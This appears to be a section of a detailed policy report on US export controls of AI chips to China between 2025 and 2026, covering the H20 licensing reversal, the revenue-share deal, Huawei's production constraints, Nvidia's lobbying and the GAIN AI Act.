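He proposed a "floating technical benchmark" rather than a complete ban. The limit would be set just above what Chinese companies could make themselves, so that Nvidia could deny them some of the market without adding much to China's capability. This would suit hawks better than safety advocates worried about a particular dangerous capability, because the limit would rise whenever Chinese chips improved.

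Democrats objected too. On 28 July a group that included Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, warned that the chips would strengthen a key adversary's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the House committees on China and foreign affairs, objected to the bargaining itself. Administration officials had called advanced chips a "negotiating chip", and the two men wrote that this undermined the purpose of export controls (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). BIS can require a licence without public consultation because the purpose is national security. If the government trades the controls for other things, companies and allies have less reason to believe that the next controls are for national security.

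The same day, twenty security experts and former officials sent Lutnick Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025). The advocacy group campaigns for safeguards on AI, and its head, Brad Carson, signed first. Other signatories included Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who had both worked on China in the first Trump administration; Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute; Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency; and the conservative economic thinker Oren Cass. Several signatories worked on technology policy, including Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress.

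They made four arguments:

- **Capability:** The H20 is better than the H100 at inference, and China's next generation of frontier AI would run on it.
- **Supply:** H20s use many of the same parts and factories as Nvidia's newest chips, so each one sold to China leaves less capacity for American buyers.
- **Military use:** China's military would use the chips and the models that run on them, whoever bought them first.
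- **Precedent:** The reversal would encourage China, and other countries that need licences, to ask for more.

The first argument overstates the evidence. For its comparison with the H100, the letter cites the Institute for Progress, which relied on the 2023 estimate by Patel and colleagues. The second argument applies to new production, but not to the chips Nvidia had already made. Nvidia had designed the H20 primarily for China, and American companies had little reason to want it when they could buy better chips. Selling the existing stock to China would therefore have done them almost no harm.

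The third argument is the hardest to settle. An American official quoted in the letter claimed that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The Cairo Review argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. Both could be partly right, because a civilian company can publish a model that the army then uses. If the army can use published models anyway, the chips matter mainly for improving the next models and running them.

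The letter does not mention loss of control over AI, accidents or safety testing, although an organisation that works on AI safeguards arranged it. The group's announcement, MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, also discusses frontier AI in China and its military use. This framing was probably deliberate, since the Trump administration was more likely to listen to security experts than to people worried about AI itself, and hawks could sign a letter about China without endorsing rules for American developers.

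Anthropic had taken a similar position before the reversal. In a March submission to the White House science office, it asked for strict chip controls on China and asked the government to test AI systems for national security risks. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said in May that DeepSeek had been overhyped but might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute".

### The 15 percent share

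Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing licences within days. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and Huang had negotiated him down. Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) called the payment an "export fee", a description that raises a legal problem because the US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports.

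The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exported goods because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the port services exporters used. A percentage of revenue also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act separately bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The administration's best defence was that the companies had agreed to pay, so the share was neither a tax nor a fee, though Nvidia could hardly refuse if it wanted licences.

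It was unclear who would bring the question to court, since Nvidia and AMD had the most obvious standing to sue but wanted to keep their licences. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government still had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement. Trump nevertheless returned to the idea in December, asking for 25 percent of H200 sales.

The revenue share also made the security case harder to follow. A payment to the US Treasury does not make H20s less dangerous if they help the Chinese military, and there is little reason to require a licence if they do not.

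### Beijing's response

On 31 July, after Washington had promised the licences but before it issued them, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden functions that would let someone track the chip or shut it down remotely. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips, which supporters of the controls had made to prevent smuggling. Those proposals were for future chips, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such a function. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

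In August, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20 and use domestic or older chips. Phenomenal World attributes this to anger over Lutnick's use of the word "addicted", which recalled the opium that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century. The remark may have affected the timing, but Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. Miller and colleagues noted that China was publicly playing down its interest in the H20. Chinese companies had ordered huge numbers of H20s that spring, so the change reflected government pressure more than a lack of demand.

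The pressure increased in September, although accounts differ on how far. Phenomenal World reports that the regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) mentions import bans only on the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another chip Nvidia had weakened for China, and says Beijing had not restricted the H200. The narrower account is more plausible, because China had no chip of its own that matched the H200, while a ban on weaker models would protect Huawei where it could already compete.

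American licensing also held sales back, since the government approved the H20 only in limited quantities. Nvidia said at the end of August that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped anything under them. It thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to late October if political tensions eased, but it sold about $50 million, roughly 1 percent of what it had sold in the weeks before the April ban.

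## Nvidia's argument that controls lose the race, and the evidence

Huang kept arguing for access to the Chinese market after H20 sales came to almost nothing. He had made the case on an earnings call in 2025, repeated it to reporters before meeting Republican senators that December, and set it out most fully in a written statement to House committees on 1 December 2026. Sacks argued much the same from inside the White House. Both men accepted that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and claimed that selling chips was the way to do it. China hawks shared that goal, so the argument could persuade them. Safety advocates had less reason to accept it, because running a dangerous model on American chips does not make it safer.

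### The argument step by step

Huang's 2026 statement appears in full in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. Together with Sacks's remarks and those of other supporters of sales, it gives an argument with four steps:

1. Leading in AI means that the world builds on American chips and software. Countries that do so become customers for American models too, and Washington gains influence over who gets the most advanced technology.
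2. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei has a home market without its strongest competitor.
3. Huawei uses that market to increase production and improve its products, and then exports them along with Chinese technical standards.
4. American chipmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research, so their own lead shrinks.

Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer. He also thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Huang had argued the second and third steps on the 2025 call, where he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He added that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip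 sales to China will help the US* (2026). His 2026 statement omits the fourth step, but The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, attributes it to supporters of engagement with China.

Huang does accept some limits. He wrote that national security must set the boundaries for sales, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He did not say where the boundaries should lie, but a year earlier he had ruled out limiting sales to degraded chips. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) that China would not accept them, so the United States should offer "the most competitive chips we can".

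### What counts as leading

Market share is a sensible measure of leadership if AI spreads gradually, as electricity did. Several officials in the Trump administration seem to think it will. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a distraction". AGI means AI that is about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and Amodei expects such systems within a few years. If he is right, how much compute each country has in those years matters far more than who supplies the Chinese market in 2035.

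Chinese policy looks closer to the gradual view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on getting industries to adopt AI. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Communist Party's approach as "very instrumental," focused on what the technology can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals. This gives some support to Sacks's measure, since China may be competing mainly for adoption. But selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies would not necessarily help the United States win that competition.

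In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) argues that selling more Nvidia chips to China would weaken American technology's position in world markets. Like Nvidia, he wants American technology to dominate those markets, but he counts cloud services, models and applications as well as chips. Alibaba and Tencent compete with American companies in those other areas, and more Nvidia chips would make them stronger competitors. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. American companies therefore had the AI cloud market outside China almost to themselves, and McGuire thought that large chip sales to China could end that.

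Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang on 3 December 2026 that the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### How far Huawei is behind

McGuire was the source of Feith's forecast that Nvidia's lead over Huawei, five to eight times in 2026, could reach 17 times by 2027. He had compared the two companies' published plans, dividing the TPP of the best chip that Nvidia sold or expected to sell at a given time by the TPP of Huawei's best.

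Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, made its own comparison in 2026. It used the B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, and Huawei's Ascend 950. Their peak speeds on 4-bit numbers are 13,500 and 2,000 trillion operations per second, which gives:

- B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 TPP
- Ascend 950: 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 TPP
- Ratio: 54,000 ÷ 8,000 = 6.75

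On this measure Huawei's newest chip has about half the power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The size of Nvidia's lead depends on which chips are compared. McGuire puts the TPP of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, at about 80 percent of the H200's, or roughly 12,700. The B300's advantage over that chip is only about 4.3 times. The newer Ascend is weaker because Huawei shrank its two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei did this because it could no longer count on TSMC, which had made many of the earlier dies. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets more usable dies from a wafer when they are small.

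Forecasts for 2027 vary even more. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire put the gap at about four times now and 26 times in late 2027. Epoch AI expects a gap of roughly 17.5 times by 2027, close to the figure Feith used. Its estimate is only partly independent because it also relies on Nvidia's and Huawei's announcements, and either company could miss its targets. Epoch AI notes reports that some systems based on Rubin Ultra, a future Nvidia chip, have been delayed to 2028.

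All these ratios compare theoretical peaks in arithmetic. The better version of the Ascend 950 reads its memory at half the B300's speed, so the gap is only twofold for work limited by memory speed. Assuming a B300 costs $40,000 and the Ascend $20,000, Epoch AI calculates that the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar.

Software widens the gap further. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei hopes to make up for weak chips by linking up to 8,192 of them in one system, but it has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well such a system works.

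### Whether a closed market makes Huawei stronger

The second and third steps of Nvidia's argument concern Huawei's future more than its present weakness. Its production has certainly grown, though estimates differ widely:

| Estimate of AI chips produced | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | none given |
| McGuire, median case for Huawei | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
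| McGuire, high case for Huawei | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Epoch AI, for Huawei | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

McGuire described his high case as very aggressive, but Epoch AI later arrived at the same number for 2025. Huawei therefore probably made about four times as many chips that year as American officials had expected all of China to make. On this point, Huang's warnings look more accurate than the official forecast.

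Huawei looks less impressive when measured by total computing power. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its TPP by the H100's. Its estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, at about half an H100 each, and 430,000 of the older 910Cs, at about 0.8 each, for a total of roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. It estimates 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei produces slightly less than 4 percent as much, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Feith cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American production. Even Epoch AI's higher estimate leaves Huawei far from replacing Nvidia in China, let alone abroad.

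Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory rather than a lack of customers. According to Epoch AI, only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 can use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the rest depend on smuggled memory or what remains of a stockpile. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it would reach 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

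Other analysts are more impressed by Chinese industry. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory one generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI says two. The SemiAnalysis and Futurum claims are both consistent with the shortage, because a die is of little use without memory, and a company that knows how to make a recent type of memory may still make very little of it.

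A protected market helps a company most when it struggles to find buyers. Huawei can probably sell every AI chip it makes, so competition from Nvidia would not reduce its output much in 2026 or 2027. Competition could lower Huawei's prices and make investors more reluctant to pay for new factories, and those effects would matter more once memory is easier to get.

The shortage also shows that export controls are several policies. The limits on memory and chipmaking machines hold back Huawei's production, while the ban on selling Nvidia's chips keeps Chinese developers from making up the difference with American products. Feith and McGuire cite Huawei's weakness as proof that controls work, which is fair for the limits on memory and machines. But a government could keep those limits and still allow sales of finished chips, so Huawei's weakness does not by itself settle the dispute with Nvidia.

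Independent evidence supports Nvidia's argument on software. Developers program its chips with CUDA, a set of tools Nvidia has refined for years with leading AI companies, which push the hardware to its limits and report faults for Nvidia to fix. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now improve CANN as American developers did with CUDA, and that the controls help this happen by pushing more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. It calls this process nascent and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

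Chinese chip exports are the weakest part of the third step for now, because China has too few chips for its own developers and little reason to send many abroad. McGuire points out that selling Nvidia chips to China would ease that shortage, because Chinese companies could use them at home and offer Huawei's chips to other countries. On that reasoning, American sales could bring forward the exports that Huang wants to prevent.

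Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule had a stronger case when they warned that other countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor of information systems at the University of California, Irvine, repeats that warning in The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), but he would still keep advanced chips from adversaries.

### What lost sales cost Nvidia

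Nvidia's accounts allow a direct test of the fourth step. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a part of its annual report, gives revenue by the location of customers' headquarters:

| Year ending | Total revenue, $ billion | China including Hong Kong, $ billion | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 60.9 | 12.3 | 20% |
| January 2025 | 130.5 | 25.0 | 19% |
| January 2026 | 215.9 | 19.7 | 9% |

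These shares are higher than older figures, such as the 13 percent often given for 2024, because Nvidia changed its method. It used to count sales by shipping destination, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains. It now counts a Chinese company's purchase for a data centre in Malaysia as Chinese revenue. The table therefore shows what Chinese customers paid, including for chips that never entered China.

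In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by 21 percent while its total revenue rose by 65 percent. Growth then sped up, with total revenue reaching $81.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, $96.2 billion in the next and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. Revenue for those nine months was more than a third higher than for the whole previous year. Each time Nvidia forecast the next quarter's revenue, it assumed none would come from selling data-centre computing chips to China.

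There is also no sign that Nvidia lacks money for research. In the quarter to October, it paid shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share repurchases, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. It had forecast operating expenses, which include research, of about $9.2 billion for the same quarter. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, more than the annual Chinese market that Huang had complained of losing.

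The loss of Chinese sales did not visibly limit Nvidia's research in 2025 and 2026, but it could later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts the company's commitments to suppliers at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. If demand elsewhere fell, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it could not use, and Chinese buyers would be worth much more to it.

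### Whether Beijing was responding to Washington

China's push for its own chips began before the American controls, so relaxing them may not weaken it. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Feith adds that China came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and telecommunications without comparable American export controls. The telecommunications example weakens Huang's comparison with 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, which he uses to show what the United States loses when China leads in infrastructure. Huawei became a leading supplier of telecommunications equipment without an American embargo.

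Beijing also kept pushing for domestic chips when Washington loosened its export controls. It discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Trump allowed them, and in August 2026 Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted the H200 as well. In a January 2026 essay quoted by The Korea Times, Amodei concluded that the Chinese were "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another".

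McGuire thought in December 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing's later restriction of the H200 counts somewhat against this, although it might have been holding out for Blackwell chips, a possibility Feith also raises. A supporter of sales could also argue that Beijing refused American chips in 2025 because the United States had cut it off in 2022 and might do so again. If so, the controls partly caused the refusals, and lifting the controls cannot quickly reverse them.

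American policy affected how Chinese companies behaved. They stockpiled memory before the 2024 controls began and moved some work to Ascend chips because they could not get enough Nvidia chips. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls, and it kept trying after attempts to loosen them. The controls probably made that goal more urgent, but the evidence does not show by how much.

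### What Chinese developers say, and why a lag proves little

Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. But McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model that same month. Feith says that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have made similar complaints in public. These companies have reasons to complain, since a chip shortage gives them an excuse for weaker models and an argument for being allowed to import chips. But they are also paying for smuggled and rented chips, which supports their complaints.

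Testers can measure how many months pass before a Chinese model matches an American one on the same tasks. This lag alone can't show whether export controls work, because nobody can observe how long it would have been without them. Opponents nonetheless conclude from a short lag that the controls have failed, while supporters credit the controls for a long one.

American cloud companies were spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, according to McGuire. He thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies cannot buy enough chips, but they may also have less money to spend. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion in funding rounds, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some Chinese developers have also prioritised efficiency and adoption over building the most capable model, partly because they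 lacked chips and partly because their government wanted them to.

China also shortens the lag in ways that do not show chips are unimportant. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or a third of China's compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. They can also train a model on an American model's answers, a method called distillation, which copies some of the American model's abilities at much lower cost. A short lag could therefore mean that controls do not matter, that Chinese companies are getting around them, or that Chinese developers have found a way to follow American ones closely without being able to lead.

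A better test would be whether the lag changed after the controls did. This is hard to measure because the United States revised its rules almost every year, and chips bought before each change stayed in use for years. Estimates of how many chips China has are more direct evidence. They show that the controls on memory and chipmaking machines have kept Chinese production low, but not how much this has slowed Chinese models.

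### The best case for selling, and the reply

The best case for selling rests on the long-term effect on software. It does not depend on Nvidia's claim about research money or the claim that Huawei is about to catch up. As long as Chinese developers can buy reasonably good Nvidia chips, most will keep writing for CUDA, and Huawei will not get the demanding users it needs to improve CANN. The United States would keep its limits on chipmaking machines and memory. Once Chinese memory production recovers, Huawei would have more chips to sell but poorer software for them. Washington could also threaten to stop the sales.

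Louis-Vincent Gave, who heads the financial services company Gavekal, compared this plan to that of a drug dealer who hooks a customer to gain power over him. But dependence gives Washington power only if Washington might cut off the chips, and if China expects that, it has a strong reason to look for another supplier. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and H200 suggest that it understood this.

A harder problem for the plan is that keeping China's developers on CUDA would take more than a few thousand chips, and selling enough to do so would add greatly to Chinese compute. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for the year, and McGuire calculated that China could not make as much itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China would gain immediately, while the harm to CANN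 would come later, if at all, because Beijing can order companies to use Huawei's chips.

This reply is strongest while memory remains scarce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. As the shortage eases, Huawei's progress will depend more on the quality of its software and the size of its home market. Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA would then be worth more than it is now, but many of them may already have left.

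## The GAIN AI Act and its removal from the defence bill, August to December 2025

In August 2025, while the Commerce Department was starting to license H20 sales again, the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Its supporters tried to pass it inside the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, to which members of Congress often attach other measures because it passes every year. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included Banks's language in his proposed additions to the bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

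### What a seller had to certify

Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren submitted a version on 2 September, which appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Under this version, a company that wanted a licence to export covered chips to China, or to another arms-embargoed country or "country of concern", had to certify that:

- it had announced the planned sale, with the price and quantity, given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms, and put them ahead of the foreign buyer;
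- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee that the export would cause a backlog or reduce production capacity for American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS had to deny any application that came without this certification.

The H20 fell just short of the measure's thresholds for arithmetic performance, as it had under the 2023 rule. But the measure also covered any chip that could read its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20 can read at 4,000. The memory provision would have written into law the approach that BIS had taken to the H20 in April.

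Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a revised text as a separate bill on 6 November, the U.S. Congress's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It differed from the September amendment in several ways that mattered to sellers:

| | September amendment | November Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | To all countries except three groups made up mostly of allies and partners | To buyers located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with a parent company there |
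| Countries of concern | Hosts, or intended hosts, of an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities | China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and other countries on two BIS lists |
| Chips | All above the limits | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Public notice | Must give price and quantity | Need not reveal prices, customers, contract terms or delivery dates |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented requests that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times |
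| Forecast of shortages | No time limit | The next 12 months |

The November bill was stricter about Chinese companies abroad because the certification now depended on who owned the buyer as well as where the chips were going. In September it had depended only on the destination, so a Chinese company buying for a data centre in Malaysia could have avoided it unless Malaysia itself counted as a country of concern.

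The sponsors made concessions on other points. They dropped a non-binding statement that the government should refuse licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also added an exemption allowing "trusted" American companies to send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent and pass annual checks.

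John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi had introduced a House version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* on 31 October, with the same core duties but without the Senate bill's protection for prices and customer names.

### One order under the November bill

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H20s to a cloud company in Shanghai at $12,000 each, or $120 million in total. Under the Senate bill, the sale would go as follows.

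1. The H20 is a data-centre chip with fast memory and the buyer is Chinese, so Nvidia needs a licence and must certify.
2. Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are for sale and waits 15 business days, or three weeks.
3. On the last day, an American university asks for 2,000 of them. It has another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards buying, so up to six weeks have now passed. If it buys, 8,000 chips worth $96 million remain for Shanghai.
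4. Nvidia checks its other orders. An American start-up has been waiting for H200s for months longer than is normal. The H20 and the H200 belong to the same generation, so BIS might well decide that they are comparable products made in a similar way. Nvidia then has a backlog and cannot certify, and BIS must refuse a licence for all 8,000 chips.
5. If there is no such backlog, Nvidia certifies that it expects none in the coming year and that the Shanghai company is not getting a better deal than Americans. BIS can still refuse the licence, because the certification only allows the application to go forward.

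The fourth step is much more restrictive than the right of first refusal, which the bill's supporters talked about most. A single overdue American order for a comparable chip could block a sale to China, even if no American wanted the chips on offer and the sale had not caused the delay. This would have applied even to H20s already in a warehouse, although selling them would have taken nothing from the American buyer still waiting. The bill would have come close to a ban as long as Nvidia had more American orders than it could fill, but would have required little more than a notice and a few weeks' wait if supply caught up.

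### Why the sponsors put American buyers first

Republicans who voted for an outright ban on the H20 would have been opposing a decision Trump had just made, but they could present priority for American customers as Trump's own policy. Banks called the measure "simply an American first amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips* reports that Moolenaar described the House version as "an America First Chip Policy in action".

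The design also let people with different aims support the same text. Banks, a hawk, argued on the podcast that American chips should not go to enemies who would use them against the United States. Warren emphasised that small businesses and start-ups should not have to wait in line behind "China's tech giants". By November the Senate bill had three Republican sponsors (Banks, Tom Cotton and David McCormick) and three Democrats (Warren, Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons).

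Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organised the July letter on the H20, campaigned for the bill from the start. In a letter of 9 September to the Senate's leaders, the group called it "pragmatic" and "pro-innovation" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). In an announcement by MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, the group's president, Brad Carson, argued that chips were scarce worldwide, so each advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use to speed up research and growth. The group was also thinking about what might follow the H20. MacKenzie noted in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China that would be more powerful than the H100.

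Carson's argument is in tension with some of the reasons safety advocates support chip controls. The bill would have moved chips from Chinese developers to American ones without reducing the number in use. That would help if the aim is to keep frontier AI in companies subject to American law, or to give those companies a lead they could use for testing. But it would not slow development overall, and Carson openly recommended it as a way to go faster.

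Microsoft and Amazon later backed the bill too, and they had commercial reasons to do so whatever their views on China's military or the risks of advanced AI. Both buy Nvidia's chips in huge quantities, so they stood to gain from priority over Chinese buyers, who include their competitors in cloud computing. The exemption for trusted companies might have been worth more to them, since it would have let them equip data centres in much of the world without applying for licences. They also design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

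### Nvidia's campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia had as much as $50 billion in Chinese sales at stake over the following year and lobbied hard against the measure. In an unusual argument for a dispute over trade with China, the company portrayed the rules as left-wing paranoia spread by AI "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. It linked these people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help as many people as possible. Some of its members concluded that they should protect humanity from AI. Their opponents in Silicon Valley, the accelerationists, want to develop AI faster for its economic benefits.

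The campaign angered national security experts and shocked Republicans who supported the bill. Many people in Washington were puzzled to be caught in what looked like a Silicon Valley feud. Banks said on Bannon's podcast that he did not know how anybody could oppose the measure.

Nvidia's claim had some basis, because people concerned about AI risk had promoted chip controls since before 2022. But Banks and Cotton had their own reasons to keep chips from China, and neither the September nor the November text contains anything about testing models, dangerous capabilities or loss of human control. People who wanted to stop AI development would also have had little reason to write a bill that guaranteed American developers more chips.

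The campaign makes more sense as an attempt to split the alliance. Hawks and safety advocates disagree about rules for American companies, and a Republican who saw the GAIN AI Act as the first step towards such rules might have abandoned it. This did not happen in the Senate, which kept the measure in the defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the measure's passage a setback for the industry's efforts to block it.

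### The White House's objections and the dispute over a shortage

The administration opposed the bill, according to Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer who wrote a critique of it for CSIS. Howell argued that the bill, like the AI Diffusion Rule, would hurt American chipmakers without protecting national security. He also applied to it David Sacks's warning that bureaucratic delays were "a gift for Huawei" and that Huawei would be filling purchase orders while American companies filled out forms.

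This objection was much stronger against the September amendment, which would have required licences for exports to most countries outside the allied groups and so brought back part of the paperwork that Trump's officials had removed in May. The November bill required licences only for buyers tied to countries of concern and removed some existing licence requirements for trusted American companies. Delays would have fallen mainly on sales to China, which the sponsors were willing to accept.

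The White House also disputed that chips were in short supply. Banks and Warren wrote in their September text that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest ones. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world.

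Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) found support for Kratsios in the earnings calls of two large buyers. In late October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", although he thought it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company had been short of space or power in recent years rather than processors. These remarks are awkward for Amazon and Microsoft, which supported a bill based on a shortage that their own executives had played down. (Both companies also donate to Brookings, which disclosed this while arguing against the bill they favoured.)

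But Warren was speaking about small buyers, and two of the world's largest customers are a poor guide to how long a start-up or a university waits, because a supplier has good reason to serve the largest customers first. The sponsors' text gave no figures for the delays. Large companies may well have been waiting for electricity while smaller ones were waiting for chips.

If Nvidia was right that no American customer went without, the ban on exporting during a backlog would have cost it little. Its opposition suggests that it expected backlogs, or feared that officials would find them where it saw none. Brookings gives good reasons for that fear. The bill would have required a seller to certify that it "cannot reasonably foresee" a backlog in the next 12 months, and a shortage that was hard to predict can look obvious afterwards. Delays at a manufacturer such as TSMC could create a backlog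 that was not Nvidia's fault. The definition of a backlog also depended on "commercially standard" delivery times, and a company and a regulator could disagree about what those were.

The November text addressed part of this problem. It required the forecast to be judged by information the seller already had, including what the seller had told investors, and it required BIS to consult the public and write guidance. But BIS would still have decided which chips were comparable, and in the example of the 10,000 H20s that decision alone determined whether the sale was allowed.

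Brookings also expected the right of first refusal to lower the price of American chips. A Chinese buyer would negotiate knowing that an American could take the chips at the last minute, and foreign chipmakers would learn from the public notices which deals were pending. The Senate sponsors had dealt with the most damaging part of this by letting sellers keep prices and customers' names private, but a notice would still have revealed that chips were on offer, and a less reliable supplier usually has to accept a lower price. Hawks, though, would hardly object to Chinese companies finding Nvidia less reliable. Brookings's more serious point, which repeats the argument about Huawei, was that Nvidia might give up on China and leave the market to Chinese competitors.

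Howell mainly complained that the bill had moved from national security into protectionism, because it rationed weaker chips in favour of American buyers. He overstated this by describing such chips as otherwise unrestricted for Chinese users, when the H20 had needed a licence since April. But he identified a real problem, because the bill's protection would have weakened once American demand was met, even though an H20 can help the Chinese army whether or not an American wanted to buy it. Hawks accepted this because the bill was stricter than the policy they had, and because they expected American demand to stay high.

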